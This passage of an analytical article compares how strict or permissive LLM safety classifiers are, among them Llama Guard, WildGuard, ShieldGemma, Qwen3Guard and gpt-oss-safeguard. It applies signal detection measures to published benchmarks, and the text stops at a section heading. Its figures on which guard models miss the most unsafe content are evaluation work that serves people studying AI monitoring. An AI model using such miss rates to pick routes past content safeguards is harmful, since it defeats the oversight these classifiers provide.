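# How LLM safety classifiers differ in permissiveness, and what determines it

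## What a safety classifier decides and how its strictness is measured

A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, is a model that labels a prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside the chatbot, and the surrounding product uses its label to pass or block the text. Meta released Llama Guard, an early open example, in December 2023. Other organisations have since published their own: WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, ShieldGemma from Google, Granite Guardian from IBM, the Nemotron safety models from NVIDIA, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI.

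Given the same prompts, some of these classifiers flag far more than others. A permissive classifier flags little, so it raises few false alarms (safe content labelled unsafe) but has more misses (unsafe content labelled safe). A strict classifier flags much, with more false alarms and fewer misses. A classifier can also flag little because it is poor at recognising harm. An operator can often correct a setting quickly, whereas poor recognition calls for a different classifier. Measured strictness also depends on the written policy, the training examples, the decision threshold and the test set, and comparisons that report one number per model do not separate these effects.

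### The input and the output

The classifier in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) takes an input with four parts. The first is an instruction to judge either the user's words or the chatbot's. The second is the safety policy, which defines what counts as unsafe, usually as a list of categories with descriptions. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is a description of the output format. The classifier replies "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score, which lets an operator choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags content.

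A classifier's label always depends on the policy in the input. To train for this, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy text in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". A classifier that passes a recipe for an illegal drug may therefore have made a mistake, or it may have correctly applied a policy with no category for drugs.

The prompts published with Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* show that later models keep the general scheme but vary the details. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran this comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose classifiers are included in it. One NVIDIA model uses nearly the same wording as Llama Guard but has 23 categories instead of six. WildGuard's template contains no policy text, and the model labels whether the request is harmful,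 whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard take a guideline or policy that the operator writes. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that reasonable policies label differently.

Anyone who compares these models must first decide how to sort their outputs into "safe" and "unsafe". For example, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which makes the model stricter than it would be if the label counted as safe.

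Classifying a prompt and classifying an answer are separate tasks. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot advises stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. Users mostly request things and chatbots mostly provide them, so the same policy must be interpreted slightly differently for prompts and answers. Checking the prompt can stop an attack before the main model processes it, while checking the answer can catch a harmful reply to an innocent request. When a model writes out its reasoning, that text can be checked too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails on such models, scores the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer separately.

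A prompt does no harm until a chatbot answers it, so its label depends partly on how much the labeler trusts the chatbot. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that test sets are less consistent with each other on prompts than on answers. It suggests that some test sets label a doubtful prompt safe on the assumption that the chatbot will respond well, while others label it unsafe. A classifier's measured strictness on prompts may not match its strictness on answers.

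### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set holds 300 prompts, which human annotators have labelled 100 unsafe and 200 safe. A classifier with invented results produces this table, the confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 40 (false alarms) | 160 | 200 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 40 of 200, or 0.20. Some papers report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 80 of 120, or 0.67. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of unsafe items in the traffic, so it can change even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

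F1, the figure that most comparisons put first, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table above it comes to 0.73. The 160 safe prompts that the classifier correctly passed do not enter the formula.

A classifier's recall and false-alarm rate together make up its operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be strict or permissive, depending on its threshold.

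Operating points are easiest to understand on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A classifier that flags nothing is in the bottom left corner, and one that flags everything is in the top right. Guessing at random gives a point on the diagonal between them. If a classifier does better than guessing, gradually lowering its threshold traces a line that bows above the diagonal towards the top left. This line is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

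Moving along the curve reduces one type of error but increases the other. A lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but also blocks more safe ones. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of classifiers on South-East Asian languages, reports this kind of trade-off between precision and recall in ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. A better classifier has a higher curve, so switching to one can reduce both misses and false alarms.

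### Separating recognition from leaning

In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out this problem among colleagues, who classified the same X-rays differently. Researchers later found that part of the disagreement came from how readily each radiologist called an image positive. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) uses this example to introduce signal detection theory, which describes an operating point with two numbers.

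The theory assumes that every item produces some amount of evidence, here evidence that a prompt is unsafe. Unsafe prompts produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. Picture two bell curves side by side with a cut somewhere along the axis; the classifier flags whatever falls to the right of the cut. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the cut to the midpoint between the centres. The formulas need only the two rates:

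d' = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function changes faster near 0 and 1, so a rise in recall from 0.98 to 0.99 increases z about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

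A d' of 0 means that the classifier cannot tell the groups apart, and higher values mean better separation. The classifier leans towards "safe" when c is positive and towards "unsafe" when c is negative. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the groups' centres lie at 0 and 2 and the cut is at 0.5. That gives a recall of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085, so d' is 2.00 and c is −0.50. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z. One common repair adds 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 0.995.

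Now take three invented classifiers on the same 100 unsafe and 200 safe prompts.

| Classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

A and B have the same F1 but would behave very differently in use. A stops 80 of the 200 safe prompts and misses 10 of the 100 unsafe ones, while B stops 20 safe prompts and misses 40 unsafe ones. Their d' is also equal, so they are in effect one classifier at two thresholds. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The difference between these values is the d' of 1.53, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is the c of 0.51. C is better at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones, and changing the threshold of A or B would not make either perform as well.

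The tie on F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. In its comparison, Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three test sets, including XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and ToxicChat, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic. If A and B kept their rates on both mixes, A would score 0.75 and B 0.70 on XSTest's mix, but A would score only 0.25 and B 0.41 on ToxicChat's. A classifier's average over such sets therefore depends partly on whether its leaning toward strictness or permissiveness suits the mix. Artificial Analysis helpfully publishes recall and specificity as well.

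Recall alone is a worse measure, because a program that flagged every prompt would rank first. Harsh and colleagues rank 14 classifiers by recall because they consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm, and they may be right about the relative danger.

Their tables also have a column headed ROC-AUC, which usually means the area under the ROC curve. That area covers every possible threshold, so it measures recognition separately from leaning. But the figures in this column match the plain average of recall and specificity at a single threshold, an average that changes with the threshold. On the curve that A and B share, this average is 0.78 at a c of 0 and 0.61 at a c of 1.5, though what the classifier can recognise stays the same.

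### Where the two numbers can mislead

The formulas assume that both bell curves are normal and equally wide, which cannot be tested with a single operating point. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d' is independent of leaning only if both conditions hold, and they consider equal width the more doubtful one. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives some support to this doubt for language models, having found unequal widths in all three models tested over 168,000 trials on factual questions. Equal widths would give a line with a slope of 1 on a plot of z(recall) against z(false-alarm rate), but the measured slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

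Those were factual questions, not safety labels, so the size of the problem for safety classifiers is a guess. But whenever the slope is below 1, d' makes a permissive setting look more discerning than it is. For example, if a classifier's line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through z(recall) = 1 where z(false-alarm rate) = 0, its d' is 1.08 at a false-alarm rate of 0.40 and 1.62 at a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Small differences in d' between a very strict and a very permissive classifier are therefore unreliable.

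In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same formulas to chat models, counting a refusal as a flag. They gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Average c was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. More explicit wording lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d', which went from 2.36 to 2.41. The choice of model had a large effect on both c and d'.

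This makes it plausible that rewriting a classifier's policy would change its strictness more than its ability to recognize harmful content. This is only an analogy, since refusing a request is different from labelling one. The evidence is also limited, because each of the three proprietary models in the study was tested on at most 30 requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that d' depends on how difficult the test items are. Values from different test sets therefore can't be compared directly, and this applies equally to classifiers.

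### The trouble with "conservative"

The literature has no standard term for whether a classifier leans strict or permissive, and papers use "conservative" for both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes WildGuard as behaving "overly conservatively" on a moderation test set from OpenAI, meaning that it flags too much. Harsh and colleagues call gpt-oss-safeguard conservative because it misses about 75% of the unsafe content in their collection. In the first sense, a conservative classifier is cautious and flags anything doubtful. The second sense matches signal detection theory, where a conservative observer seldom answers "yes", which here means seldom flagging content.

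Other terms are also ambiguous. In Qwen3Guard's strict mode, controversial content counts as unsafe, but Harsh and colleagues call labels stricter when fewer texts count as unsafe. *TRACE* calls a guardrail with many false alarms "overly sensitive", which is unrelated to sensitivity in the sense of d'. Here "strict" means flagging much and "permissive" means flagging little.

### What a systematic difference requires

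One classifier is systematically more permissive than another only if it is more permissive on several test sets, preferably ones written under different policies. On a single set, the gap may only reflect which classifier's policy is closer to the annotators'. The value of c also depends on the annotators' policy, so a c of 0 is not a universal neutral point. If the annotators relabel borderline prompts as unsafe, every classifier that passes those prompts looks more permissive. This makes c useful mainly for comparing classifiers on the same prompts.

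A difference in c also counts as a difference in permissiveness only if a difference in d' does not explain it. In the table above, B and C both stop exactly 10% of safe prompts, but C has a c of 0 and B has a c of 0.51, which suggests a lean towards "safe". B's c is higher because its unsafe prompts lie closer to its safe ones, which lowers the midpoint between them and leaves the same cut further above it. B is worse than C at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, and calling it permissive would misdescribe it.

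You can detect this by comparing the raw rates. A classifier that is more permissive than another in the full sense has both lower recall and a lower false-alarm rate, as B does compared with A. A classifier with lower recall and the same or a higher false-alarm rate is worse on that test set. Many real pairs will differ both in strictness and in how well they separate harmful from harmless content, and then both d' and c need to be reported. Specificity alone, which Artificial Analysis uses to point readers towards permissive models, doesn't distinguish B from C because both score 0.90.

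Sample size also limits how small a difference in c can be detected. With 100 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, the standard error of c is about 0.09 at rates like B's, so two classifiers should differ by roughly 0.25 before the difference is treated as meaningful. The test set must also contain its own safe prompts, because the false-alarm rate, and therefore d' and c, can't be calculated without them. Harsh and colleagues drew 79,331 texts from four sources, but all the safe texts came from one source, so the other three can't be used on their own to calculate d' or c.

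## How far current classifiers differ when tested side by side

At their default settings, open safety classifiers differ greatly in how much they flag. When Harsh and colleagues ran 14 of them on the same texts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 84.0% of the unsafe ones. Nemotron, WildGuard and Granite Guardian each caught between 69% and 77%, and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma caught 45%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9%.

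Separating how readily a classifier flags text from how well it distinguishes harmful text from safe text in these results also requires the false-alarm rates, which depend heavily on which safe texts the collection includes.

### What the 79,331 texts are

About 85% of the collection comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings from English web pages. Most of the rest comes from BeaverTails, a human-labelled dataset. The remaining 257 items are harmful requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two tests of how chatbots respond to such requests. Harsh and colleagues kept eight categories of harm, including violence, hate speech, harassment and profanity, and removed items about cybercrime, weapons, fraud and privacy. The collection therefore mostly measures how classifiers react to offensive language and gives little information about how they react to requests for dangerous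 help.

All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, and their labels come from automatic toxicity scores rather than human reviewers. The dataset pairs each opening with a continuation, and Perspective API scores both for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores on each of seven dimensions, took the highest average and labelled the text unsafe if it exceeded 0.5. The classifiers saw only the opening. If an opening scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the text counts as unsafe, so a classifier that passes the harmless opening is marked as having missed an unsafe text.

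Many of these labels are also borderline. The paper's counts at different cutoffs imply that about 37,500 of the 67,521 texts from RealToxicityPrompts have toxicity scores within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. More than half of the safe texts score between 0.4 and 0.5. False alarms in this test are often on text that nearly counted as unsafe, so the false-alarm rates will probably differ in ordinary traffic. The leading classifiers still rank in the same order by recall at other cutoffs.

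With this many texts, the standard error of d' is about 0.01, so chance hardly affects the results. The labels are a much larger source of uncertainty.

### Leaning and recognition in the same results

Harsh and colleagues publish recall and precision, which we can use to calculate the false-alarm rate. Qwen3Guard's recall of 0.8397 on 43,393 unsafe texts means it correctly flagged about 36,440 of them. Its precision of 0.6879 means those were about 69% of all its flags. The other 16,530 or so were false alarms on the 35,938 safe texts, a rate of 0.46.

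The table applies this arithmetic to seven classifiers. Only the recall column contains published figures. The last two columns repeat the calculation for RealToxicityPrompts alone, where safe and unsafe texts come from the same source and have the same kind of label.

| Classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c | d', RealToxicityPrompts only | c, RealToxicityPrompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
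| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.84 | 0.46 | 1.09 | −0.45 | 0.95 | −0.37 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.77 | 0.31 | 1.24 | −0.13 | 1.10 | −0.06 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 1.07 | −0.10 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.16 | +0.09 | 0.99 | +0.18 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1.07 | +0.65 | 0.87 | +0.74 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.80 | +0.83 | 0.45 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.78 | +1.07 | 0.63 | +1.15 |

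The classifiers differ more in criterion than in sensitivity. The criterion ranges over about 1.5, and the order from strict to permissive is the same in both versions of the calculation. Five of the seven classifiers have a d' between 1.07 and 1.24 on the full collection, so they lie near a single trade-off curve. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard lie clearly below it.

Of the classifiers tested, WildGuard and ShieldGemma come closest to behaving like a single classifier at two thresholds. Harsh and colleagues rank them third and eleventh, with F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.59, yet their d' is the same to two decimals. WildGuard catches 74% of the unsafe texts and flags a third of the safe ones, while ShieldGemma catches 45% and flags an eighth. But equal d' implies equal ability to recognise harm only if the scores for safe and unsafe texts form equally wide bell curves. If the slope on the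 z-scale were 0.7 instead of 1, a classifier as good as WildGuard would catch about 55% of the unsafe texts at ShieldGemma's false-alarm rate. ShieldGemma would then be somewhat worse at recognising harm as well as more permissive.

Llama Guard 4 separates these texts less well than ShieldGemma. It flags almost the same share of safe texts, 11% against 12%, but catches 12 percentage points fewer of the unsafe ones. This comparison doesn't depend on any assumption about bell curves. Llama Guard 4's c is also 0.18 higher, but about three quarters of that difference follows from its lower d'.

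The same reasoning gives a rough split of the 51-point gap in recall between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. If an operator lowered Llama Guard 4's threshold until it flagged 46% of the safe texts, as Qwen3Guard does, its recall would rise from 33% to about 76%, given a d' of 0.80. Leaning would then account for about 42 points of the gap and recognition for the other 8. With a slope of 0.7, leaning would account for about 31 points, which is still most of the gap. Recognition counts for more on RealToxicityPrompts alone, where it accounts for about 16 of 58 points.

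Nemotron is more accurate than WildGuard on this collection, with higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate, but the two are almost equally strict. Qwen3Guard is stricter than both, partly because its "controversial" label is counted as unsafe. If that label were counted as safe, its recall would be 47%.

Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard do not flag most of the harassment and profanity in the collection, which may be correct under their own policies. Their d' might therefore be higher on a test that matched those policies.

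The paper also has a figure with a confusion matrix for each classifier, and most of the false-alarm rates calculated from that figure are higher than those in the table above. Llama Guard 4's would be about 27%, which would reduce its d' to 0.2. The paper's tables of precision, accuracy and other measures are safer to rely on, because they agree with each other and conflict with the figure.

### Prompts to chatbots

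Artificial Analysis used text closer to what a deployed classifier receives. Of its 7,232 prompts, 5,083 come from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot demo. Another 450 come from XSTest, whose safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests. The remaining 1,699 come from WildGuardTest, a mix of synthetic and human-written prompts from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made WildGuard. All three sets include safe prompts.

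Artificial Analysis reports that some models block more unsafe prompts but also more safe ones, while others block fewer of both. Its written commentary doesn't name the most or least restrictive models. NVIDIA, its partner in the project, made four of the 15 models tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it discloses the prompts it used, so others can check the set-up.

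Only four models are the same in both comparisons: Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron classifier and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Artificial Analysis tested a later version of Granite Guardian than Harsh and colleagues did, and larger versions of Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma. For ShieldGemma, it tested the 9-billion-parameter model and they tested the 2-billion-parameter one.

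The same model can be given different instructions, which matters most for gpt-oss-safeguard because the operator supplies its policy. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy with nine prohibited areas, including weapons, malware and exposure of private information. Under this policy, everything else is safe, including sensitive topics that come up in education, news, fiction, prevention, defence or general discussion. One of the policy's examples labels a romance scene between consenting adults as safe, and there is no rule against profanity. Artificial Analysis used the same policy text for both sizes of the model.

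Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard policy prompts for their own categories but did not publish the wording, which makes the recall of 24.9% hard to interpret. The published results could mean that the model passed much of the web text because it followed broad exemptions in the prompts, like those of Artificial Analysis, or that it failed to apply prompts that prohibited all profanity and harassment.

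Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library for running guardrail models, has published test results for individual classifiers. Its *Nemotron Content Safety* reports a 26% false-alarm rate on XSTest for NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, which Artificial Analysis also tested. *Wild Guard* reports a rate of 1.2% for WildGuard on the same test. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, that would be 65 false alarms for Nemotron and 3 for WildGuard.

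The two classifiers have nearly equal F1 scores on OpenAI's moderation test set, at 0.824 and 0.816, but the Nemotron model could block many more harmless questions that sound alarming. It also flagged 67% of the safe prompts in the sample from OR-Bench, another dataset of such questions. According to Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores can be compared only if they come from the same dataset revision. The two classifiers' pages don't specify the revision of XSTest, but a different revision seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

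It is also hard to judge a classifier from a single false-alarm rate. WildGuard flagged 33% of the safe texts in the collection of Harsh and colleagues but only 1.2% of those in XSTest. The safe texts in the first set were often close to the toxicity cutoff, while those in XSTest were written to be clearly safe despite their wording. The developer's name does not predict strictness either. The larger Nemotron classifier had slightly fewer false alarms than WildGuard on the web text, but the smaller one had far more on XSTest. Without recall figures for XSTest, however, we cannot tell how much of the gap there comes from a leaning toward flagging.

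### A common lean towards "safe"

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report, in *POLY-GUARD*, that 19 classifiers, including commercial moderation services, lean in one direction as a group. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from the policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies, in areas such as social media, finance and law. They then had language models with little safety training write texts that broke a given rule, and used a further prompt to produce a safe text on the same topic as each one. The resulting collection has over 100,000 items, about half of them safe.

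On the social media items, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. Kang and colleagues found that precision tended to exceed recall in other areas too. Precision exceeds recall only when a classifier flags fewer items than are unsafe. If half the items are unsafe, such a classifier also has a positive c. In that case, a classifier with exactly these average values would flag about 20% of the safe items and have a c of 0.44.

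Kang and colleagues call this tendency to miss unsafe content a "conservative bias". Most of the classifiers show it. On messages between users, the F1 and recall values imply that precision exceeds recall for 16 of the 19. The exceptions are WildGuard, the smaller Granite Guardian and a classifier that runs on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o.

The average also includes products that caught few of the unsafe messages in this test. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 13%, and the first version of MD-Judge, an open classifier, caught about 1%. Their policies might not cover the rules tested, or the classifiers might not recognise violations, so these low figures are weak evidence that developers prefer misses to false alarms.

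Kang and colleagues tested some of the same models as Harsh and colleagues, and in both studies WildGuard is stricter than Llama Guard 4 and separates unsafe from safe text better. In Kang and colleagues' results, WildGuard has higher recall in 11 of the 12 areas reported, all but law. On messages, recall is 85% for WildGuard and 55% for Llama Guard 4, and their false-alarm rates work out at roughly 39% and 22%. These rates give a c of about −0.4 for WildGuard and +0.3 for Llama Guard 4, and a higher d' for WildGuard.

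Whether ShieldGemma or Llama Guard 4 is more permissive depends on the test. In Harsh and colleagues' collection, ShieldGemma 2B caught more of the unsafe items than Llama Guard 4. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 caught more in all 12 areas, and that ShieldGemma caught less than 6% of the unsafe items in ten of them.

### Agreement on individual answers

Two classifiers can flag the same share of items but disagree about which ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) provides a way to check for this. The study tested whether chatbots give more harmful answers when they receive documents along with a question. Five open chat models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma 2B then classified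 the nearly 7,000 answers.

The three classifiers flagged similar shares of the answers: 14.1% for Llama Guard, 16.9% for ShieldGemma and 19.6% for WildGuard. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma.

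Together with the flagging rates, these values roughly show how the flags overlap. If two classifiers ranked all answers identically and differed only in their thresholds, the strict one would flag every answer that the permissive one flagged. Llama Guard and WildGuard come fairly close to this. They agree on about 90% of the answers, and WildGuard flagged roughly 85% of those that Llama Guard flagged, along with many others. Much of the difference between them on these answers could therefore come from a difference in overall strictness.

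ShieldGemma does not fit this pattern. It flagged 16.9% of answers overall, compared with Llama Guard's 14.1%, but only about 60% of the ones that Llama Guard flagged. It flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, where Llama Guard flagged 14.8%, and 26.0% of the answers about assault, where Llama Guard flagged 8.2%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran ShieldGemma with four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, none of which is specifically about fraud. Changing ShieldGemma's threshold would not make its labels match Llama Guard's.

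d' and c cannot be calculated from these answers, because people did not label them for harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three classifiers flag it, so each classifier would be judged partly against its own output.

### Model size

The two most permissive of the seven models in the table above are also the two largest. But in Harsh and colleagues' own statistics, the correlation between the logarithm of model size and recall is 0.21 across the 14 classifiers, so larger models have slightly higher recall, if anything. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, and the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. They therefore don't support the "inverse correlation" between size and performance that Harsh and colleagues describe, which they suggest may arise because developers train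 larger models to prioritize avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses.

The sign of the correlation depends on which models are included. Three of the 14 are small classifiers for toxicity, politeness and hate speech, with at most 270 million parameters. Without them the correlation is −0.23, which fits the claim that larger models are more permissive. Leaving out Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard as well changes it to +0.45 for the remaining nine. Large models therefore appear more permissive only because of these two, which come from different developers and also differ from the other models in their policies and training.

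Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. Kang and colleagues tested three such pairs, and the results point in different directions:

- Granite Guardian 5B has lower recall than the 3B version in all 12 areas. On messages its recall falls from 82% to 66% while its precision rises from about 63% to 74%, so there the larger model is the more permissive one.
- ShieldGemma 9B has higher recall than the 2B version in 11 of the 12 areas.
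- Llama Guard 3 8B has higher recall than the 1B version in six areas and lower recall in the other six.

The 1B version of Llama Guard has a higher average F1 than the 8B version, at 0.485 against 0.423, because it flags nearly half of everything. On messages it flags 44% of the unsafe items and, by calculation from its F1, about 45% of the safe ones. The two rates are within about four points of each other in every area, and its d' is close to zero. Kang and colleagues use the pair to argue that small classifiers can outperform larger ones, but the 1B model's results look much like those of tossing a coin for each item, which gives an F1 of 0.50 when half the items are unsafe.

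OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results from an internal test with several policies. Gpt-oss-safeguard had an accuracy of 43.6% with 20 billion parameters and 46.3% with 120 billion, while the general-purpose gpt-oss models of the same sizes scored 32.1% and 32.5%. The sixfold increase in size added less than 3 points, whereas the safeguard versions scored at least 11 points higher than the general-purpose models of the same size. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms alike, so these figures don't show whether the larger model is more permissive.

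## Whether the differences hold across test sets, languages and tasks

A classifier can look strict on one test set and permissive on another without changing its behaviour, because annotators draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, ShieldGemma 9B's F1 score (out of 100) on English prompts is 10 points higher than WildGuard's on OpenAI's moderation test set but 19 points lower on Aegis, a dataset from NVIDIA.

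| Classifier | F1 on OpenAI's set | F1 on Aegis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 72.1 | 89.4 | +17.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.1 | 90.3 | +16.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, version 2 | 81.0 | 81.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 67.8 | −5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | 71.5 | −8.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1 | 70.3 | −11.8 |

PolyGuard is a multilingual classifier, and is not the POLY-GUARD test of Kang and colleagues.

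### Why the order reverses

This crossover can occur even when neither classifier changes how strict it is. In a set of 100 prompts, 30 might be plainly harmful, 30 borderline and 40 harmless. A strict classifier flags the harmful and borderline prompts, and a permissive one flags only the harmful ones. If the annotators count borderline prompts as unsafe, the strict classifier gets an F1 of 100, and the permissive one gets 67 because it misses half of the 60 unsafe prompts. If they count borderline prompts as safe, the scores swap, because half of the strict classifier's flags become false alarms and the permissive classifier makes no errors.

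On this explanation, Aegis has stricter labels than OpenAI's set, so the classifiers that gain on Aegis should be the strict ones. The table fits this prediction. WildGuard gains the most, while the classifiers that lose are ShieldGemma and both versions of Llama Guard, which were also the permissive ones on the web text that Harsh and colleagues used. Qwen3Guard 4B shows the same crossover between its two modes. Its strict mode scores 68.3 on OpenAI's set and 90.8 on Aegis, while its loose mode scores 80.7 and 76.3.

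If this explanation is right, WildGuard should lose points on OpenAI's set through lower precision, because it flags prompts that OpenAI's annotators considered safe. This is consistent with the Qwen Team's remark that WildGuard flags too much on this set. They based the remark on a plot of precision against recall, from which they also judged WildGuard well aligned with Aegis.

However, a different mix of prompts could have a similar effect, as it did for the invented classifiers A and B on the mixes of XSTest and ToxicChat. Separating the two causes requires a test where the texts stay the same, the labels change and the error rates are known.

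### Moving the line on the same texts

To check their choice of toxicity cutoff, Harsh and colleagues relabelled the texts from RealToxicityPrompts with five cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7. They kept the unsafe label on the 11,810 texts from other sources throughout. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the number of texts labelled unsafe from 71,852 to 19,372, out of 79,331.

The classifiers' outputs stay the same, so Qwen3Guard flags about 53,000 texts in every version. But its recall rises from 71% at the lowest cutoff to 92% at the highest, because the texts that still count as unsafe are more blatant. Its precision falls from 97% to 34% and, by the same arithmetic as before, its false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 58%, because the milder texts it flags now count as safe.

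The table gives the criterion, c, at three of the cutoffs, calculated from the published recall, precision and counts. A positive c means the classifier leans towards "safe".

| Classifier | c at cutoff 0.3 | c at cutoff 0.5 | c at cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | +0.06 | −0.45 | −0.82 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | +0.53 | −0.13 | −0.52 |
| WildGuard 7B | +0.39 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | +0.67 | +0.09 | −0.33 |
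| ShieldGemma 2B | +1.10 | +0.65 | +0.27 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | +1.08 | +0.83 | +0.53 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | +1.42 | +1.07 | +0.81 |

Relabelling the texts shifts every classifier's c by about 0.5 to 1. WildGuard leans towards "safe" under one set of labels and towards "unsafe" under another, so its lean depends on the labels as well as the classifier. A change in the share of unsafe texts cannot explain the shift, because c depends only on recall and the false-alarm rate.

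The differences between classifiers are much more stable. At all three cutoffs, Qwen3Guard is the strictest of the seven and gpt-oss-safeguard is the most permissive, and the gap between them is 1.4 to 1.6. Only close neighbours swap ranks, Nemotron with WildGuard and ShieldGemma with Llama Guard 4.

Results for recall are similar. At a cutoff of 0.5, the five classifiers with the highest recall are, in order, Qwen3Guard, Nemotron, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian. Their relative order is the same at every cutoff, except that Nemotron and WildGuard tie at 0.7. At 0.3, PoliteGuard, a small classifier for politeness, moves ahead of MD-Judge, and Granite Guardian drops out of the top five.

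The ranking by F1 changes with the cutoff. Qwen3Guard ranks first of the 14 classifiers at a cutoff of 0.3 and tenth at 0.7, while ShieldGemma rises from eleventh to third. WildGuard leads ShieldGemma by 24 points at 0.3 and trails it by one at 0.7. The two also swap places between OpenAI's set and Aegis, but here the texts are the same. At 0.3, flagging every text would score 95, above Qwen3Guard's 82.

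This test varies only the level of toxicity that is allowed. Real safety policies also differ in the subjects they cover, and the ranking of the classifiers may be less stable when the subject changes.

### Misses that the written rules permit

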